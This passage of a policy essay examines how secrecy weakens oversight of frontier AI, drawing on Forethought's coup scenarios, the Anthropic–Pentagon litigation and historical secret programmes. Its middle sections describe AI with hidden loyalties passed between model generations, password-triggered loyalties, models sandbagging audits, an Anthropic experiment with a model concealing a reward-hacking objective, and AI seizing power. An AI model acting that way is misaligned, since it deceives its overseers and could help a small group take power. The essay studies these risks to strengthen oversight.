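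The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the researchers' letter, removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also write in the letter that they fear the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

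On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. Without seeing the messages, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly if they had been less critical.

Whichever account is right, the case shows that a company can apply its confidentiality rules to conversations about safety and investigate possible breaches itself, even when those conversations may be about its own failures. SB 53 might not have helped, because its new protections cover reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not reports to METR or a researcher at a nonprofit.

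The case is only indirect evidence about classification, because OpenAI acted under its own policies and nobody has said that the information was classified. The researchers could publish a letter, argue with the company on social media and explain their work to reporters. In a classified programme, they might have needed permission to publish the letter, and prosecutors could have become involved. This fits Kokotajlo's prediction that a secret project would treat insiders who speak out as traitors, but one dispute at a company does not confirm it.

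### Why insiders should not decide alone

The engineer may be wrong. Perhaps the model deleted the logs because someone told it to free up disk space, and only another team knows this. An investigator who can see all the records could find this out in a day, whereas a public accusation might mislead people for months.

Disclosure can also do serious damage even when the leaker wants a public debate. In 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools received from Joshua Schulte, a former agency engineer. WikiLeaks said its source wanted people to discuss who should control cyberweapons. An internal CIA report called the leak the largest loss of data in the agency's history. An engineer who leaked a model's weights, or exploits the model had written, could cause harm of the same kind.

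These are good reasons to send a warning to someone who can check it and keep it secret, but not to punish an engineer who has done so.

The case for the official route also depends on the people who receive a warning being independent and able to act. Inspectors general can investigate and recommend, but they cannot order an agency to switch off a model, and few of their staff are likely to be experts on misalignment. The President can also remove them, and in January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the one at the Defense Department, who would probably have received the engineer's warning in the second setting.

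## Does secrecy make it easier to concentrate power through AI?

A project that hides a dangerous model from outsiders may only be making a mistake, but a leader who wanted to use AI to take or keep power would hide it from them deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives the fullest account of how such a power grab could happen. It argues that a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, once AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It describes three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

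These are forecasts, which Forethought illustrates with invented scenarios. But each scenario works only if certain people fail to notice something, and secrecy affects who can notice it.

### AI that is loyal to one leader

Today a coup needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. Forethought worries that armies and governments will replace them with AI systems that obey. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

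Someone could spot this flaw by reading the "model spec", the document that describes how a model should behave and that developers train it to follow. A legislator or military lawyer with no technical training could read the spec and ask what the robots will do if the President orders something illegal. If officials classify the spec and only the chain of command reads it, the people best placed to spot the flaw all work for the leader who benefits from it.

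For military systems, Forethought recommends showing the full spec to several independent parties and publishing a redacted version. Some redaction makes sense because an enemy who studied every rule might find ways to confuse the systems. But an enemy would gain little from learning that the systems must refuse illegal orders.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty behaves like a spy. It seems to serve the institution that uses it, but it works for somebody else. Forethought thinks that the leaders of AI projects are the likeliest people to create one:

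1. A chief executive replaces the staff who build models with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive orders these systems to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
4. An army tests one of the later models, finds nothing wrong and deploys it.

The first step has become easier to imagine since Forethought published its report in April 2025, because Claude now leads a growing share of Anthropic's research. The other steps remain speculative. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought considers the deception seen so far basic and easy to discover.

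Inserting a sophisticated hidden loyalty into an AI model today would take a lot of technical work, so colleagues would probably notice. Outside the company, an auditor could look for it in the training data and code, and a rival company could use its own AI to examine the model. Secrecy can keep both out. If one secret project gets far ahead, outsiders may also lack AI good enough to find what the project's own AI has hidden. A government that merged all frontier development into a single project would leave no rival to examine its models. However, good security makes it harder for anyone to tamper with a model.

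### Why the same audit can find misalignment

To find a hidden loyalty, an auditor has to work out whether a well-behaved model is pursuing a goal it does not reveal. An auditor who suspects deceptive misalignment has the same task, except that the suspected goal emerged by accident during training instead of being given to the model by a person. Forethought therefore uses one term, "alignment audit", for an investigation into hidden objectives.

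It recommends that this work build on a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three that could study its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. One experiment with four teams is limited evidence, but it suggests that a government or company that withholds weights and training data makes both dangers harder to find.

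The two searches differ in some ways. A person who inserts a loyalty may leave traces, such as changes to the training code, so an auditor should also check the project's logs. That person could make the loyalty depend on a secret password, which ordinary tests would not include.

Audits for misalignment and audits for hidden loyalties differ most in who can be trusted to do them. A project's leaders usually want to know whether their AI is misaligned, so an honest internal team can help them find out. But if the leaders inserted a hidden loyalty themselves, they would also control the internal team. A small group of insiders is therefore a poorer substitute for outside auditors when the danger is a hidden loyalty.

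The two dangers can also occur together. Forethought points out that people might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal to them, and then lose power to it.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

The third risk factor is that one politician could have much stronger AI than their opponents. This is a risk even if the army has no robots. With millions of AI workers, each better than the best human strategists, lawyers and hackers, the politician could find legal loopholes, run propaganda campaigns and break into military networks.

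Forethought expects that as AI becomes more dangerous, companies will keep the most capable models from the public and then from most of their own staff. The people at the top may escape these restrictions, because a chief executive can claim to need full access for productivity and a head of state for national security. Secrecy would then both hide the unequal access and be used to justify it.

Employees who lose their access would notice, and so might an auditor who can see who is using the AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Forethought wants AI projects to share this information with trusted outsiders and publish a redacted version. Outsiders cannot rely on testing the model instead, because a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on the tests.

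Forethought would generally have companies share strategic abilities widely, give hacking abilities first to people who defend important systems, and restrict military abilities to a few government bodies that can watch each other. The American review's use of trusted partners follows the same reasoning for hacking, although officials approve the partners in secret. Forethought most wants to avoid a single person or organisation having a dangerous ability that nobody else has.

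### Briefings for a few members of Congress

American law generally requires the President to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed. In extraordinary circumstances, however, the President can limit notice of a covert action (an operation abroad in which the United States hides its role) to the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

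A secret military AI project would more likely be a special access program. The Secretary of Defense can waive the normal reports to Congress on such a program and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee.

These briefings reduce the risk of leaks and include both parties, but the legislators may not understand what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few who knew about a secret NSA surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and security rules kept him from consulting his staff. A legislator who hears that a secret model has passed its alignment tests would face a harder problem, since even experts disagree about what such tests prove.

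The rules also allow long delays. Since 2010, the President has had to give written reasons for limiting a covert-action briefing to the Gang of Eight. The President then has 180 days to either inform the full committees or explain why the limit should continue, and an AI company can release several new models in that time.

The choice of agency also affects which legislators learn about an AI programme. The NSA answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees, which do much of their work in secret. NIST answers to committees on science and commerce, which mostly meet in public. An intelligence agency that reviews AI also has a conflict of interest, because it may want to use the hacking abilities it is supposed to assess. The NSA has hacking expertise that a civilian agency would struggle to match, but it could share that expertise without running the review.

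### The state secrets privilege

Someone who believes an agency has misused AI can sue, but the government may be able to keep the evidence out of court. The head of a government department can claim the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). If the judge agrees there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, neither side can use the evidence, however badly the person suing needs it. The case can continue without that evidence, but the judge must dismiss the case if the government cannot defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

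The government may be able to keep information out of court even after it leaks. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret site in Poland. Journalists had reported on the site, and the European Court of Human Rights had concluded that it existed. The Supreme Court still upheld the state-secrets privilege because the contractors' testimony would have amounted to official confirmation of the site's existence.

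In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft and blamed the contractors for the delays. The contractors replied that the government had withheld technology they needed, but the courts could not examine this defence without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when they went to court. If an AI company and the military had a dispute over a classified system, a judge might likewise be unable to decide who was right.

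### National-security exclusions from AI law

Laws on AI often exclude national security. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The main reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI has a similar exclusion.

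The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act still covers a system that a company sells to both hospitals and an army, and a military system that a government later gives to the police for ordinary law enforcement. But a regulator has to know about the new use to enforce the law. If the ministry has classified that use, the government that wants the exclusion may be the only party that knows whether the system qualifies.

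National law and courts can still control military AI in each country. But the exclusion removes the uses that matter most to Forethought, such as military robots, from the Act's published rules and from oversight by an outside regulator.

### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two American cases from 2026 show how much difference publicity can make. In the first, a Commerce Department letter of June 12 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the letter's controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

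The government published no reasons, and Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak, and described the weakness as minor and common to other models. This may have been true, but the public had only Anthropic's word for it, and the company had a commercial interest in saying so.

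Some people suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security argued that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. A public explanation might also have helped those companies protect their users.

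It would have been hard to get a court to rule on whether the order was lawful. The most likely legal basis for the letter was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts Commerce's decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but these arguments are harder to win. Once Commerce had lifted the restriction, a judge had little reason to decide the question.

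The early access Commerce gave to selected partners was a mild, temporary form of exclusive access, and its purpose seems to have been defensive. There is no public evidence that any official used it to gain power. But officials could decide who had access without giving reasons, and someone with worse motives could do the same.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

The earlier dispute produced far more evidence. Much of it is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27, 2026.

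American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance. In late 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws without anticipating what AI could do.

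Both restrictions address the danger of AI that obeys one leader. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, because it cannot see what the department asks Claude to do, and it cannot change a model or switch it off once the department has deployed it. As a result, only the department could know whether it was complying with the contract.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

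Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to the military.

At first, the published reasons were mainly these two social media posts, which accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. The formal justification, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, was dated March 2, three days after the announcement, and Anthropic saw it only after going to court.

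The memo warned that a hostile company could put "hidden biases or backdoors" into an AI model that nobody fully understands. This is essentially Forethought's concern about hidden loyalties, and an army would be right to take it seriously. But the memo did not explain how Anthropic could do this or why the department's own tests would miss it. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

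### What the courts decided

The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the President's order and Hegseth's measures in March, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The government won on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing.

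She also found that the department had bypassed safeguards that Congress wrote into the law. The law requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any milder measures. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

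The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit considered the designation under a 2018 law on government purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the department's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

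On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. The majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude posed a risk the law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over how the law defines that risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Judge Lin has rejected the wider ban on doing business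 with Anthropic.

If the appeals court's decision stands, officials may have wide discretion over AI suppliers. Every frontier model is unpredictable to some extent, so a department could exclude almost any company by citing this and saying it does not trust the company's leaders. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

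### What the public learned from the lawsuits

Because of the lawsuits, anyone can now compare the government's reasons with what it was doing at the time. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed with Amodei how the government might work with Anthropic on Mythos.

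The government's explanation also changed under questioning. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no way to do this, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. If the memo had stayed secret, nobody outside the department could have tested the original claim.

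Outsiders could follow the case and contribute to it. The legal journalist Roger Parloff watched a California hearing by video and posted a running account. In Washington, briefs supporting Anthropic came from 149 former judges and from employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, joined another brief. In California, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the risks of frontier models. One of the statements that angered the government was a developer's safety finding that its own model was not reliable enough to control weapons.

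The lawsuits might have revealed much less. The law at issue in California lets the Secretary limit disclosure of the reasons for excluding a supplier, and bars federal courts from reviewing actions under that power. Lawfare argues that the bar may protect only the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had other ways into court anyway. Another company might be less fortunate, especially if its dispute involved a classified operation and the government also claimed the state secrets privilege.

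### Companies can use secrecy to gain power too

The government's supporters think Anthropic was the one seeking unaccountable power, since voters can remove a President but have no say over who runs the company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. But he argues that a company embedded in military systems should not be able to veto lawful operations, and that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

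This argument is stronger if the company is also secretive. A chief executive with exclusive access to the strongest AI might hide it from the government as well as from the public. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then much of industry. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the company's robots to build an army of small drones and takes over the capital. A government that had no access to the company's most advanced models might learn of the danger too late.

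Keeping security agencies out of AI companies would therefore protect one small group from another. Agencies have investigators, legal powers and, in the last resort, an army, so they may be the only outsiders that a very powerful company cannot ignore. But Thayer's argument assumes that officials are accountable for how they use AI, and voters cannot judge that use if it is classified and Congress hears little about it.

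Forethought proposes letting several groups see inside a project, including officials, legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and a large number of employees. A company and an agency can check each other to some extent, but this fails when they agree. Hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to an internal memo that the press later obtained. He was criticising a competitor and may have been unfair, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how the military uses OpenAI's models.

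## What did secrecy do to oversight in earlier government programmes?

Governments have opened some of the files from earlier large secret programmes, so historians can see what officials hid, from whom, and what went wrong. Outsiders cannot yet do this for the review of frontier models.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The War Department hid the money in general items of its budget, and most members of Congress approved the spending without knowing its purpose.

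In 1943 a Senate committee led by Harry Truman and investigating waste in war contracts asked about a huge plant at Hanford in Washington State, which was part of the atomic bomb project. The Secretary of War asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. A handful of congressional leaders learned about the bomb in 1944. Truman got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after he became President.

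Joseph Stalin had known about the Manhattan Project for years. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, each gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Kokotajlo's comparison between Soviet spies and an uninformed Congress is therefore accurate. The secrecy seems to have worked better against Germany and Japan, the wartime enemies.

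Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. The Army told workers only what it thought they needed to know. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. The Army had wanted to keep it from the workers, but the head of Los Alamos insisted on telling them and sent Feynman to explain. Feynman told this story some 30 years later, so he may have embellished it.

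Manhattan Project scientists who objected to using the bomb could raise their objections only through the chain of command. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use it on Japan before publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until August 1, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later, though it might not have changed his mind.

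The project still succeeded. The law professor Oona Hathaway, in *Secrecy's End* (2021), writes that its scientists worried about working without outside advice, and that the government largely solved this by hiring most of the country's top people in the field. She doubts this would generally be possible today. It would be especially hard in AI, where several competing companies each employ some of the best researchers.

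### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body handles it. In a 1947 memo quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), the Commission told staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

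A congressman held hearings on radiation research in 1986, but they attracted little attention. In 1993 a New Mexico newspaper named some of the plutonium patients, and the Energy Secretary began opening the files. President Clinton then appointed a committee of 14 private citizens and ordered agencies to give it any relevant document, secret or not.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. The government also deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times. Full details of 250 releases near Pueblo lands in New Mexico came out only in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

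Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably harmed nobody. Some helped doctors develop treatments, such as radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer. But at least several hundred uranium miners died of lung cancer after the government, which was studying them, failed to require ventilation in the mines or to warn the men adequately.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found in its *ACHRE Report* that officials had kept information secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and because they feared the public would misunderstand it. In a few cases this secrecy prevented patients or their families from seeking redress. Atomic Energy Commission officials said publicly that they kept information secret only for national security, but privately they cited public relations. Even when information was not classified, officials sometimes told researchers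 to keep it from the press.

Even the rules that protected patients were hard to find. In 1947 the Commission's general manager wrote that researchers must get written consent before giving patients harmful substances, but few researchers seem to have received his letter. In 1953 the Defense Secretary adopted a consent rule in a Top Secret memo, though the Army soon issued an unclassified version. Agencies did not generally take effective steps to enforce such rules, according to the findings chapter of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*.

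Researchers did widely follow another Commission procedure, a review of the physical risks of radioisotopes that was part of a well-publicised programme. Publicity may not have been the main reason, because the Commission supplied the isotopes and could refuse anyone who skipped the review. But people can't follow a rule they have never seen, or complain when somebody breaks it. The unpublished framework for frontier models has this weakness.

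In an interim assessment, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments thought that secrecy was not necessarily the main obstacle to understanding the past, because so much information was public but scattered. Scientific journals had published much of the research, but until 1994 nobody had both the job of putting the information together and the access to do so. Even then, only fragmentary records survived for most experiments, partly because officials in secret programmes often had not made or kept adequate ones. An AI project that deleted its logs when it retired a model would leave later investigators with the same difficulty.

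### *United States v. Reynolds*

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. Three widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, even for the judge to read in private. The judge therefore treated the widows' claims as proved and awarded them $225,000 (the figure is from the Justice Department's later brief in *Herring v. United States*).

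In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the Supreme Court overturned an award to the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force plane carrying secret equipment. The Court did not read the accident report, because it found a reasonable danger that the report mentioned the equipment. This was the first time the Court had recognised the state secrets privilege (Fisher, 2007). The widows later settled for less than the original award.

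Around 2000, a daughter of one of the men killed found that the Air Force had declassified the report. The Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003) describes more than 250 pages attributing the crash to poor maintenance and training. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the secret equipment had nothing to do with the crash.

The families went back to court and alleged fraud, but lost. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005) reports that the appeals court found an "obviously reasonable" way to read the Air Force's statements as true, even though the papers revealed no military secrets. The officers may sincerely have wanted to protect details of the bomber. If a judge had read the report in 1950, the widows could probably have been given the parts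 about maintenance.

The Air Force's own investigators had found the causes of the crash, but secrecy prevented the widows from using the findings to hold the Air Force responsible. A good internal investigation of an AI failure could be just as useless to the people the failure harmed.

### The telephone-records programme

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records gave the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. At first the agency did this on the President's authority alone. From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually meets in secret, approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

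On paper, the programme had plenty of oversight. Judges renewed it about every 90 days, the intelligence committees received briefings, and Congress twice extended the law. Each of these checks was weaker than it looked:

- The court heard only from the government. It wrote no opinion explaining why the programme was legal until August 2013, two months after the public learned of it.
- In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules since 2006. Fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 17,800 numbers on one watch list met the required standard of suspicion. The agency explained that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.
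- In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not circulate a document describing the programme to other members before they voted to extend the law.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which should have reviewed such programmes, had no members from January 2008 to August 2012.

*USA Today* reported in 2006 that telephone companies were giving the NSA call records, but the government did not confirm the report. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme but could not reveal it, asked the Director of National Intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". That June, the *Guardian* published a court order that Edward Snowden had leaked.

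Officials defended NSA surveillance by saying it had helped to stop more than 50 terrorist plots. In October the agency's director conceded to senators that telephone records had been crucial in only one or two cases.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014) then examined the classified evidence. It could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. That suspect was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found them anyway. The programme had also supplied extra leads on known suspects and helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection. The board concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme but found no evidence of bad faith.

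Two of the five members dissented from the recommendation to end the programme. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the chairman said all five supported 10 of the 12 recommendations. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress voted to end bulk collection.

Of these cases, the telephone-records programme best supports the common-cause argument, because the same secrecy weakened the court, most of Congress and outside critics together. The board's work suggests that people with clearances can assess a secret programme well, but the board studied this one only after the leak, when senators and the President asked it to.

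### Naval reactors: secrecy with a strong safety record

The US Navy classifies the designs of the reactors that power its submarines and aircraft carriers. It says it has run these reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) without a reactor accident.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for more than 30 years until 1982, built an unusually strong internal check:

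- One director is responsible for every reactor from design to disposal, serves for eight years and answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department. Nobody can blame a failure on another office.
- Examiners from outside the ship regularly test each crew, and a crew that fails may have to stop operating its reactor until it has retrained.
- The director's representatives at shipyards and laboratories report problems straight to headquarters, without going through the managers they watch.
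- Civilian nuclear-safety experts with clearances review new reactor designs.

The Navy keeps the programme's technical content secret but publishes figures on its workers' radiation exposure and on radioactivity around its ports. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress and had often criticised the Energy Department's other nuclear sites, found no significant deficiencies at the programme's laboratories.

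The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had a much worse record. A coolant failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 killed ten people. Soviet builders were more rushed, so inspections may not explain the whole difference. But since both programmes were secret, secrecy alone cannot explain why one was so much safer.

Outsiders cannot fully verify the US Navy's reactor safety record. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. The Navy does not count this as a reactor accident, but a leading explanation is that flooding caused the reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. The Navy began releasing most of the records from its inquiry into the sinking only in 2020, after a retired submarine commander sued.

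Rickover's system also checked crews and contractors better than it checked Rickover himself. In 1985 the Navy Secretary censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the programme. An AI project that copied the Navy's methods might catch technical faults but overlook misconduct by its director. Its technical job would also be harder, because an AI system's hidden goals are much more difficult to measure than a radiation leak.

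### How secrecy leads to poor decisions

In 1997 the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, completed only the second review of government secrecy that Congress had ordered. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* calls secrecy a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. The commissioners accepted that some secrecy saves lives, but they found that accountability for secrecy "barely exists" and that officials too often use classification to hide how they make policy.

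About three million people in government and industry could classify information. They did so an estimated 3.6 million times in 1995, and more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old were still classified. The commission proposed a law that would make officials weigh the public benefit of disclosure before they classified anything. Members of both parties introduced a bill, described in Relyea's *Managing Secrecy*, but Congress never passed it.

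The volume has grown since then. In 2008 officials made about 23 million decisions to classify new documents that drew on existing secrets, according to Hathaway. The figure reached 95 million in 2012 and was around 50 million a year from 2015 to 2017. The government then stopped publishing it. A new counting method explains much of the 2009 jump, but not the earlier growth. Nobody knows how many documents the government produces in total, so the share that is secret may not have risen.

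Hathaway, who had a Top Secret clearance at the Pentagon in 2014 and 2015, blames overclassification on incentives. Officials who classify too little can damage their careers, but she never heard of anyone in the offices she worked with being disciplined for classifying too much. They often have to decide in seconds. A single Top Secret sentence can make a ten-page memo Top Secret. Some officials also choose a high classification because busy colleagues will pay more attention to the document.

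She argues that secrecy harms decisions in two main ways. First, it stops people from consulting those who know more. Officials planning a secret operation in one country may not be able to ask the government's own regional experts how neighbouring countries would react. The chairman of the commission on the September 11 attacks blamed barriers to sharing information for the failure to detect the plot.

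Second, secrecy protects decisions from criticism, so mistakes last longer. Hathaway quotes Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, who told Congress that extreme secrecy had led to "a lot of mistakes" in the Bush administration's surveillance programme.

Officials may also undervalue public information. In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan describes a 1960 survey of 1,000 Cubans that found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. American agencies received the results, but in April 1961 the United States launched the Bay of Pigs invasion anyway, relying on a popular revolt that never came. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified. Officials who read secret test results on AI models could similarly undervalue published safety research.

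Secrecy can even keep information from the President. In *Secrecy*, Moynihan recounts how the Army decrypted wartime Soviet cables that helped expose spies in the Manhattan Project, but never passed them on to Truman.

Hathaway relies on examples and her own experience, and nobody has measured how often secret decisions turn out worse than open ones. Her best evidence that officials could safely reduce secrecy is also an anecdote. A former official told her that the government once moved about 80% of its satellite imagery to a lower classification so that more people could use it, and that he knew of no resulting harm.

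### How far do these cases apply to AI?

People study these cases because something went wrong and somebody found out, sometimes by luck, so the sample is not random. Worse programmes may still be secret, and programmes in which secrecy did no harm attract less interest.

The legal scholar Mark Fenster argues in *The Implausibility of Secrecy* (2014) that government secrecy frequently fails. If so, fewer bad cases may remain hidden. But in late 1993 the General Accounting Office could report only 13 deliberate releases of radiation, and later searches found several hundred. The cases are therefore useful for learning how oversight can fail, but not for estimating how often.

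These cases also provide better evidence about public accountability than about misalignment. In most of them, officials avoided questions about money, consent, negligence or the law. Only the uranium at Oak Ridge closely resembles a technical danger that people missed because of secrecy, and a misaligned AI might also try to deceive its overseers, which uranium cannot do.

Private companies develop frontier AI, and because they need customers and investors, their work is probably harder to keep secret than a government programme. But a company can add commercial secrecy to the government's, and it may have no equivalent of the congressional committees that at least received briefings on the telephone records.

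The biggest difference may be speed. Even the shortest delay below would outlast many generations of AI models.

| What was secret | Started | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1945, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima | 3 years |
| The names of plutonium patients | 1945 | 1993, through a newspaper investigation | 48 years |
| The B-29 accident report | 1948 | About 2000, when a victim's daughter found it | About 52 years |
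| The telephone-records programme | 2001 | 2013, through a leak | 12 years |

Late disclosure still had some value. The government compensated some of the plutonium patients' families, and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records. After a loss of control over AI or an AI-enabled coup, disclosure might come too late for anyone to remedy the harm.

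## Do the security benefits outweigh the loss of oversight?

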